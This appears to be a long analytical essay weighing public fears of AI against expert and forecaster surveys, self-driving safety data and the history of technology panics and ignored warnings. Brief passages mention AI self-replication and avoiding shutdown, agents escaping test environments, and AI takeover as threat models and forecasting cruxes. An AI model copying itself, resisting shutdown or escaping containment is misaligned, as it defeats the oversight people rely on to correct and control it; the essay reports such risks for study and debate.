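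People may worry too little about AI fakes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56 per cent of adults were confident they could tell a real video from an AI fake. Yet 28 per cent had shared a video and later learned that AI had made it. The true figure must be higher, since some people never find out.

The public also gives lower odds of a major disaster than specialists do. Between 19 May and 10 June, the LEAP researchers asked how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's estimate was 35 per cent. Experts gave a median estimate of 62 per cent, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 70 per cent. They most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

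Specialists' figures also depend heavily on how researchers collect them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the 272 participants considered 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85 per cent. LEAP's experts thought that a major event, if it came at all, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies only about a 16 per cent chance of one by then. The risks overlap, and losses that build up over five years can reach a given total more easily than losses from a single event,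 but these differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

More evidence supports the fear of hacking than any other fear in the October poll. The 73 per cent who see a high risk are probably right, and people who dismiss the danger because their own computer still works are not worried enough.

### Self-driving cars

About six in ten American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has the best record to set against this fear. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles driven up to June, which found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

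The analysis is Waymo's own, and it provides much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million ordinary miles would produce only about three deaths, and a difference of one or two could be due to chance.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

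People rarely make these kinds of mistakes. A human driver who misreads a roadblock makes one mistake, whereas every car in a fleet that runs the same software may make it on the same night. An average safety record over millions of uneventful miles is a poor guide to the risk of such a widespread failure. But people seem too afraid of being hurt by a self-driving car on an ordinary trip. Many of them would ride with a human driver without worrying, although the human is more likely to injure them.

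### Extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, carried out the newest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 of those who replied were eligible.

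The surveyed researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the previous survey, in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

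The question set no deadline, so a researcher who answered 10 per cent may have been thinking of this century or of the next thousand years. It also combined extinction with a permanent loss of power that some people might survive. And the 90 per cent who did not reply may think differently from those who did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on who answers. It put a very similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the average answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent.

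Forecasters have mostly given lower figures, usually for more precisely defined events.

| Who answered | When | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3 per cent |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | None | 10 per cent |
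| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | Deaths of more than 10 per cent of people | 2100 | 5 per cent |
| Four leading AI models | September 2026 | Deaths of at least 10 per cent of people | 2100 | 12.3 per cent |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the 2022 figures. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which contrasts the LEAP forecasts with the 25 per cent chance of extinction within decades that it attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The institute began collecting forecasts from AI models after one matched superforecasters on its forecasting test in July. The models also disagreed with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

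LEAP's experts thought the risk depended heavily on how fast AI advanced. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists among them both reasoned that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate to find out why superforecasters and AI specialists differ so much (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. For two months they read each other's arguments and tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

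Neither group moved much towards the other. Few of the near-term events they thought of would have brought them closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and knowing the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, their estimates were much closer, at about 40 per cent for the worried and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The groups disagreed less about whether AI could do terrible harm than about how soon. The sceptics expected slow change and plenty of time to react, and they wanted strong evidence before believing in something that had never happened.

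Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, mainly in politics and economics. Their record on AI is poor. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave 8.6 per cent, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Panels with more specialists have been cautious too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. This suggests that the panel expected slower progress than there has been, although a single early success does not refute a forecast of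 60 per cent.

LEAP's latest forecasts also predate the Hugging Face breach in July, and some specialists have become more alarmed since then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, or by working from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Nobody can do either with extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can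 tell a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented event from a 10 per cent chance. Narayanan advises LEAP and values its other work, so this is not a general complaint about forecasting.

Their argument undermines low estimates as much as high ones. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) notes that there has been no major case of AI intentionally harming people. This is somewhat reassuring about present systems but is little evidence about more capable ones, and nobody could revise the odds after an extinction.

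The fear of extinction cannot be graded precisely, but the risk can be roughly compared with that of dying on the roads. Suppose LEAP's 5 per cent is right and the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. Each person's risk would then be 0.5 per cent over about 74 years, or roughly 0.7 in 10,000 a year, which is about three-fifths of the risk of dying on American roads. If AI progress is rapid, the experts' estimate doubles and the risk slightly exceeds that of the roads. On these figures some worry is reasonable, and dismissing the risk altogether would require a reason to think the panel is far too pessimistic.

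Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct don't treat it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. Either many of the 27 per cent did not quite mean what they said, or they fear AI far less than their belief warrants.

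### Whose opinion counts as expert

Pew published its best-known comparison of public and expert views on AI in April 2025. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Job losses were expected by 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of the experts. Optimists can cite these results as evidence that people who understand AI do not fear it.

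But Pew's experts were mostly people who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, which means many of them build AI or study it for a living. AI Impacts surveyed a similar population a few months later, and its median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power was 10 per cent. The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI will probably do a great deal of good and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

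Other kinds of expert see things differently. The 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round of LEAP, included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel's 58 superforecasters were listed separately. An economist on that panel may know a great deal about how firms adopt new machines without knowing anything about how to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

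The public expects even less of AI than the experts do. Portfolio reports that ordinary people predicted slower progress than LEAP's experts on 71 per cent of the questions. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10 per cent. People still expect AI to make life worse, so their fear does not seem to come from an exaggerated idea of what it can do.

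The public and the researchers agree more closely on which dangers matter most. Asked about the next 30 years, 83 per cent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, authoritarian control and inequality. Fewer than half said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The October poll shows a similar order, with hacking and lost jobs well ahead of extinction.

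The public and the researchers differ more over whether to slow AI development. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of Americans thought slowing it would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. In December 2024, 34 per cent of the researchers were more hopeful about a faster pace and 34 per cent about a slower one.

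## Whether past fears of technology count against this one

People who think the public is overreacting to AI often point out that earlier generations panicked over trains, novels and comic books. Most of those panics now look silly, and the fear of AI may look just as silly in fifty years.

### Moral panics and technopanics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made "moral panic" a standard term in 1972, with a book about British reactions to fights between teenage mods and rockers. In a moral panic, as Cohen described it, people come to see a group, an event or a thing as a threat to society's values. Newspapers portray it in stereotypes. Editors, politicians and religious leaders denounce it and propose remedies, and eventually the alarm fades.

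Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* summarises five criteria that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed in 1994 for recognising a moral panic. In a moral panic, people are concerned about something, hostile to whoever they blame for it, and broadly agreed that the threat is serious. Their reaction is out of proportion to the threat. It is also volatile, which the history blog Points explains as rising and falling quickly.

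The fear of AI meets some of these criteria. Concern is widespread, and many people are hostile to the AI companies. But the fear has not been very volatile, since Pew found the same share of Americans more concerned than excited in 2026 as in 2023. Disproportion is the difficult criterion because it is what people dispute. Anyone who calls the fear a moral panic is assuming that the danger is small, and still needs to give a reason for thinking so. In its introduction, for example, *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) calls the fear of extinction clearly exaggerated before weighing any evidence about the risk.

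A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use the word more loosely, for any intense public, political and academic response to a technology. They accept that a technology can set off a technopanic and still be dangerous.

### How panics about technology come and go

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses this case to introduce a four-stage cycle, which she named after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must roll a boulder uphill for ever.

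1. A technology spreads quickly, often among children, and people blame it for some social change that already worried them. They tend to assume that it affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start again from nothing. They ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later which children and which content. Without a shared theory, they cannot apply what they learned about radio to television, or what they learned about television to smartphones.
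4. The research comes too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has caught the public's attention, and the cycle restarts.

Fear of comic books went through the same stages. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to many children's maladjustment. Senator Estes Kefauver raised his own profile by investigating comics, and lawmakers restricted what they could contain. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

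Orben's explanation of why these alarms keep returning does not show that they were false. Parents stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, and no study had settled whether radio did harm. Orben also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms become obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, she has since warned that scientific methods cannot keep up with digital technology and has called for a better system before AI exposes society to further risks.

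In May 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, in which Grady and Castro describe a more comforting cycle. In the first stage, "trusting beginnings", few people know about the invention. In the "rising panic" that follows, campaigners, threatened industries and journalists compete to make the most outrageous claims. Fears then deflate as people use the technology and see its benefits, and in the last stage everyone moves on. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text and images, in the rising panic, and advised governments to delay laws aimed at it until the hysteria had passed.

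Grady and Castro discuss printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and one physician blamed it for tooth decay. Musicians feared that recordings would put them out of work, and in 1942 their American union stopped its members from making records. Grady and Castro consider that fear unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But sound films did put most cinema orchestras out of work within a few years, and the concert revenues of the 2020s did not help the musicians who lost those jobs.

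How the cycle ends also depends on which technologies are chosen as examples. Fear of books, records and films faded because they turned out to be worth having. But the public trusted asbestos for decades and grew afraid of it as evidence of harm accumulated. Many more Americans have used AI since Grady and Castro wrote, yet the share who are more concerned than excited has not fallen. This does not refute the cycle, because the cycle has no timetable, but a forecast that fear will fade at some unspecified time is hard to test.

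Psychologists have found evidence that part of the fear of new technology comes from unfamiliarity. In an experiment in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, people rated an unfamiliar technology more favourably when told that it dated from before their birth. Something similar could be making older people wary of AI. It explains less about Americans under 30, who met AI earlier in life and are the only age group whose concern has kept growing. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with an innovation makes people less likely to think it corrupts the young. It also cautions that a new technology could still be dangerous.

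### News coverage and the fear of AI

Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues blame the news media for much of the fear. They describe a 2023 competition for headlines that led to a *Time* cover about "the end of humanity". But they picked their examples to illustrate extreme rhetoric, so the examples cannot show how common it was.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had people rate passages about AI from 30 years of the *New York Times*. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Their sample ends in 2016, long before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether journalists have exaggerated the danger since. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* cites newer research which found that talk of sentient or superintelligent machines encourages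 both utopian and apocalyptic predictions. None of this work measures how much of the public's fear comes from the news.

The danger might be real even if journalists amplified the fear. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 American warnings about threats to health from 1948 to 1971. According to *Resources*' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be right as the others.

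### The argument from past false alarms

LeCun recommends a website called the Pessimist Archive, which collects old newspaper cuttings about the terrible things people expected from new inventions. The argument that such collections support goes like this:

1. Trains, electricity, novels, comics and many other new technologies alarmed the public.
2. Those alarms were false or greatly exaggerated.
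3. AI is a new technology that alarms the public, and it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. So the alarm over AI is probably false or greatly exaggerated.

This is an inductive argument, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. Its strength depends on how many past cases there are, how fairly they were chosen and how closely they resemble AI.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the argument with more frightening cases. Over the past century, many people have expected bombers, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution or global warming to end civilisation, but none has so far. The essay suggests that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. It also concedes that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from this pattern.

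### The printing press

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is the printing press. He says the press made everybody smarter because cheap books gave ordinary people a reason to learn to read, and he expects AI to make humanity smarter in the same way. Without the press, he says, there would have been no Enlightenment and no American or French Revolution. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it created about 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, because once people could read the Bible for themselves, they disagreed with their priests. But he thinks nobody today would call its overall effect negative.

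Palladium estimates that the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, the worst of the conflicts, killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people and closer to 40 per cent in the hardest-hit regions. Princes also fought it for territory and power, so the press was at most one cause among several. But if LeCun is right about the press's part in the wars, someone who warned in 1500 that printing would tear Christendom apart would have been correct. The press would then be a better example of a technology that was worth having despite terrible harm than of a false alarm.

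Whether the printing press was a success also depends on who is judging. Readers who enjoy its benefits five centuries later can easily say it was. The people of Magdeburg, where soldiers killed some 20,000 in 1631, suffered much of the harm and received little of the benefit. A parent who fears what AI will do in the next 20 years is worried about harm to people now alive, and LeCun's verdict on the press does not address that worry. It also does not address the fear of extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

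LeCun illustrates the harm of excessive caution with the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect the calligraphers who copied books by hand. He asks whose jobs a ban on AI would protect. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence for such a ban is thin. The general point holds without this example, because industries often exaggerate the dangers of a competitor.

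### Which technologies belong in the comparison

Novels, jazz, radio and comics dominate the usual lists of past technology fears, and people feared them mostly for what they might do to the minds and morals of the young. Those fears are reasonable precedents for the worry that chatbots will make children lazy, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI agents can break into a bank, because they were not about that kind of harm.

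Each fear of AI should be compared with its own precedents. For job losses, the natural precedent is the alarm over earlier machines, which was partly correct. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, as people had warned. The blogger thinks the benefits were worth it overall, but adds that our ancestors might have disagreed.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for the fear that AI could cause extinction, and Palladium counts the fear of them as a failed prophecy. But the main prediction was that a large nuclear war would destroy civilisation, and no such war has happened, so the prediction is untested. Palladium does give reasons to doubt it, including that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than models of nuclear winter had predicted. Those reasons come from physics and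 don't depend on whether earlier prophecies failed.

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In the Second World War, bombers destroyed large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. Baldwin foresaw the kind of harm but overestimated its scale, so it would be misleading to call his warning either a false alarm or accurate.

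Palladium also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even during the Industrial Revolution. If that is right, the record of such fears consists of perhaps half a dozen cases in a century, which is a small sample on which to base any confident rule.

Warnings can sound alike even when the dangers differ. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) compares two American protest movements of the 1950s, one on the left against radioactive fallout from bomb tests and one on the right against adding fluoride to drinking water. Both groups warned that distant leaders were forcing an invisible poison on everyone, and Mazur found their rhetoric often almost interchangeable. But later research made a good case that fluoridation was safe, while worry about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended most atmospheric testing.

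### Warnings that people ignored

A list of false alarms proves little if the person who compiled it was looking only for false alarms. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander says that he keeps meeting people who cite one groundless fear, such as the old fear of coffee, as evidence that AI is safe. He replies that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm. To use past panics as a guide, someone would have to show that they are more common than ignored warnings. (Alexander adds that even the coffee example fails. Kings feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.)

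Asbestos is the best-known case of an ignored warning. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers. In 1930 a government study found lung disease in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced dust controls in some factories the following year, but did not ban all asbestos until 1999. About 5,000 people a year still die there from past exposure.

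Leaded petrol drew warnings almost as soon as it went on sale. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. American companies suspended sales and resumed them in 1926. The United States began to phase the fuel out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

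For more than 40 years, nobody feared CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Engineers introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Some countries banned CFC sprays, but manufacturers disputed the science and other uses continued. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production.

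Because governments eventually acted, CFCs now appear on lists of disasters that never happened. Palladium cites them, along with acid rain and city smog, as evidence that industry can solve the problems it creates. But it also notes that most wealthy countries passed laws in the 1970s that made companies install cleaner technology. People who feared pollution had demanded those laws, so their fear helped limit the harm.

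Cured meat is a smaller example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in bacon and ham, can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators lowered the permitted amount rather than banning nitrites, and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the reaction. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals. Two critics of regulation still listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

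Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The claim is credible for bacon because inspectors measured the chemicals before and after the change. It would be much less credible for the American swine flu scare of 1976. The government planned to vaccinate everyone but reached only about a fifth of the population, and there was still no epidemic.

### Counting false alarms

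Mazur's 31 warnings are a fairer sample than most because hindsight had less influence on which cases were included. The researcher Edward Lawless chose them for a 1977 book because they were public controversies, at a time when the truth about many of them was still uncertain. Mazur later judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so in this sample a public alarm about a technology's effect on health was slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The cases are few and mostly concern chemicals, drugs and radiation, so the proportion may not hold for software.

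A larger study looked for false positives, the needless precautions that worried Sunstein. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. They judged this mainly from reviews by international and national scientific bodies.

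Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, expecting a plant disease to destroy much of the crop. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.
- In 1976 the American government began mass vaccination against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but, most scientists now think, not in people.
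- American regulators were slow to allow irradiation of food to kill germs, although reviews have found irradiated food safe to eat.

About a third of the 88 alarms turned out to be real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and cases in which the critics had considered only one of several dangers.

Even the four genuine mistakes were mostly reasonable when officials made them. The swine flu virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Like the bather's fear of the replica shark, the fear of swine flu was warranted but not fitting. The vaccination campaign it prompted still led to some deaths.

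Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but rejected the result. He argued that Hansen and his colleagues had classified highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, and in others a statistical association as proof of a cause. These criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers, but they remained confident that genuine false positives were rare.

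The number of false positives depends heavily on how unsettled cases are treated. If all of those risks turned out to be imaginary, it would rise from four to about 33, or 38 per cent of the total.

Whoever is right about the sorting, 4 in 88 is not the rate at which alarms in general prove false. The 88 cases are all alarms that someone, usually a writer hostile to regulation, had already called false. The list omits warnings that nobody called false and false alarms that nobody wrote about.

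The study also left out mistaken fears that did not lead to regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella, many British parents refused the vaccine. Large studies found no link. Hansen and his colleagues did not count the scare as a false positive, because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine throughout. That makes sense in a study of regulators, but the public's fear was clearly out of proportion to the danger.

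Hansen and Tickner go too far when they say that false positives are few compared with ignored warnings. They cite a 2001 European Environment Agency volume whose case studies all concern ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. This is suggestive, but nobody has counted both kinds of mistake in a random sample of all past warnings.

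### Disasters that would leave no historians

If a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it, so any history of technology will show no human extinctions. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010).

Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets each invent ten frightening technologies. On half of the planets, all ten are harmless. On the other half, each technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. All 1,000 safe planets survive, as do about 349 of the dangerous ones (0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.349). Historians on all 1,349 surviving planets can report that people feared ten technologies and none killed everyone, but on about a quarter of these planets the eleventh technology still has a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

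These historians do learn something from their own survival. Before the first invention, the average chance that a technology would destroy a given planet was 5 per cent. Among the surviving planets, it is about 2.6 per cent. On these assumptions, ten false alarms out of ten cut the estimated risk roughly in half, which is much less reassuring than such a record seems. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason about their own survival in this way.

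The problem affects only disasters that kill everyone. If new technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it. No such records exist, which is some evidence against catastrophes of that size, at least from the technologies people have had so far.

### What an alarm is worth as evidence

LeCun says that people fear any change. If he is right, their fear of AI is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

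Suppose that 10 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people panic about all 100. Then 90 per cent of the panics are false alarms, but a feared technology still has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as before anyone panicked. Now suppose that people are slightly more discerning, and fear all 10 dangerous technologies but only 45 of the 90 harmless ones. Most panics are still false alarms, 45 out of 55, but a feared technology now has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous, nearly double the original chance. Public fear would be evidence against danger only if people were more likely to fear a harmless technology than a dangerous one, and no study of past panics has found that.

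History is more useful for telling good warnings from bad ones. In Mazur's sample, warnings were more likely to be true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be true if the news wasn't already full of similar threats when they appeared.

The warnings about AI and hacking look strong by the first of these signs, because they rest on published tests by researchers. The warnings about extinction are harder to judge. Many come from eminent scientists, but usually in interviews, open letters and resignation posts, and they concern systems that nobody has built yet. Both kinds of warning also came during a public scare, which was a bad sign in Mazur's sample. But these signs only indicate odds, and a warning that shows bad ones can still be right. Rachel Carson warned about the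 pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) as a journalist and a citizen, when other health scares were still fresh in people's minds.

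## Whether tools are morally neutral

The case for optimism about AI also relies on the premise that AI is a tool, so its effects depend on the people who use it. This premise usually rests on the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies are not good or bad in themselves and only their uses are. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. People often take the thesis for granted (Heyndels, 2023), but most philosophers who study technology reject it.

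### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who calls a technology neutral may be making any of three claims:

- **Values:** the object has no values in it, whatever its makers and users may value.
- **Blame:** the object is never at fault for what people do with it.
- **Behaviour:** the object does not change what people are likely to do.

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is plainly true about blame, since courts try the person who fired the gun. But *On Guns and other Devices* points out that the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, also uses it to oppose gun control. That argument works only if access to guns doesn't affect how people behave. If easy access to guns made killing more common, a government could have good reason to restrict them even if every murderer were fully to blame.

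Critics of the slogan mostly attack the claim about behaviour. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* says that guns are much more "biased" towards killing than pillows, even though people have smothered relatives with pillows. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* accepts that people do the killing, but argues that owning a gun can incline someone to act in certain ways without compelling them. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, add that no court would acquit a man who said his machine gun made him do it. When people blame guns for a school massacre, they mean that it would have been less deadly, or would not have happened, if guns had been harder to get.

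Personal experience is a poor guide to how much a gun changes its owner. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that holding a gun turns a person into a potential gunman. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that he carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service and it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. Canada knew that if he kept carrying it, he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Researchers can test whether guns change behaviour by comparing how often people with and without guns kill, allowing for the possibility that people who already expect violence are more likely to buy a gun.

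### Pitt's challenge

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defended the claim about values in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller reconstructs his main argument like this:

1. If an object contains values in more than a trivial sense, people can identify those values by examining the object.
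2. Nobody can identify values by examining an object.
3. So objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

In support of line 2, Pitt discusses a road bridge on Long Island whose planner allegedly wanted to keep poor and black people away from the beaches. He asks critics to point to the value on the blueprint, and argues that the height of the bridge is a number like any other, such as the depth of the roadbed. On the bridge itself he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Pitt thinks that even if the planner was a racist, the racism was in the planner and not in the bridge.

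Pitt also argues that if objects did contain values, they would contain too many. A university football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a possible career to the players, while some professors may think it has no place at a university. Hundreds of decisions went into building it, each reflecting somebody's values. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these as the stadium's value, and that a critic who includes them all has said only that people make decisions for reasons. According to Costa and Andrade, this is the claim he defends most seriously, although it is weaker than saying that objects cannot contain values.

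Pitt also suspects his critics' motives, because blaming a machine lets people avoid blame themselves. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis can serve equally well as an excuse, since arms dealers can say they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a man who dealt with the technical side of buildings and left politics to others. He later admitted that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work. He attributed that devotion to the apparent moral neutrality of technology. Even if a weapon itself can't be blamed, the people who design or sell it may share the blame with the person who fires it.

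### Intentions and functions

Heyndels first asks how strong the neutrality thesis is meant to be. Pitt writes that technologies *cannot* embody values. This is a claim about every possible artefact, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it. Critics can therefore accept that hammers are neutral, as long as they show that some other possible artefact is not.

Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. Unlike a stone, a hammer can be faulty, because it has a purpose. A list of its measurements would leave that purpose out. Historians can discover an artefact's purpose from letters and plans, and biologists do something similar when they work out what the heart does. If a device's purpose is morally good or bad, then evidence about its purpose is evidence about its value, although nobody can weigh or measure the value itself.

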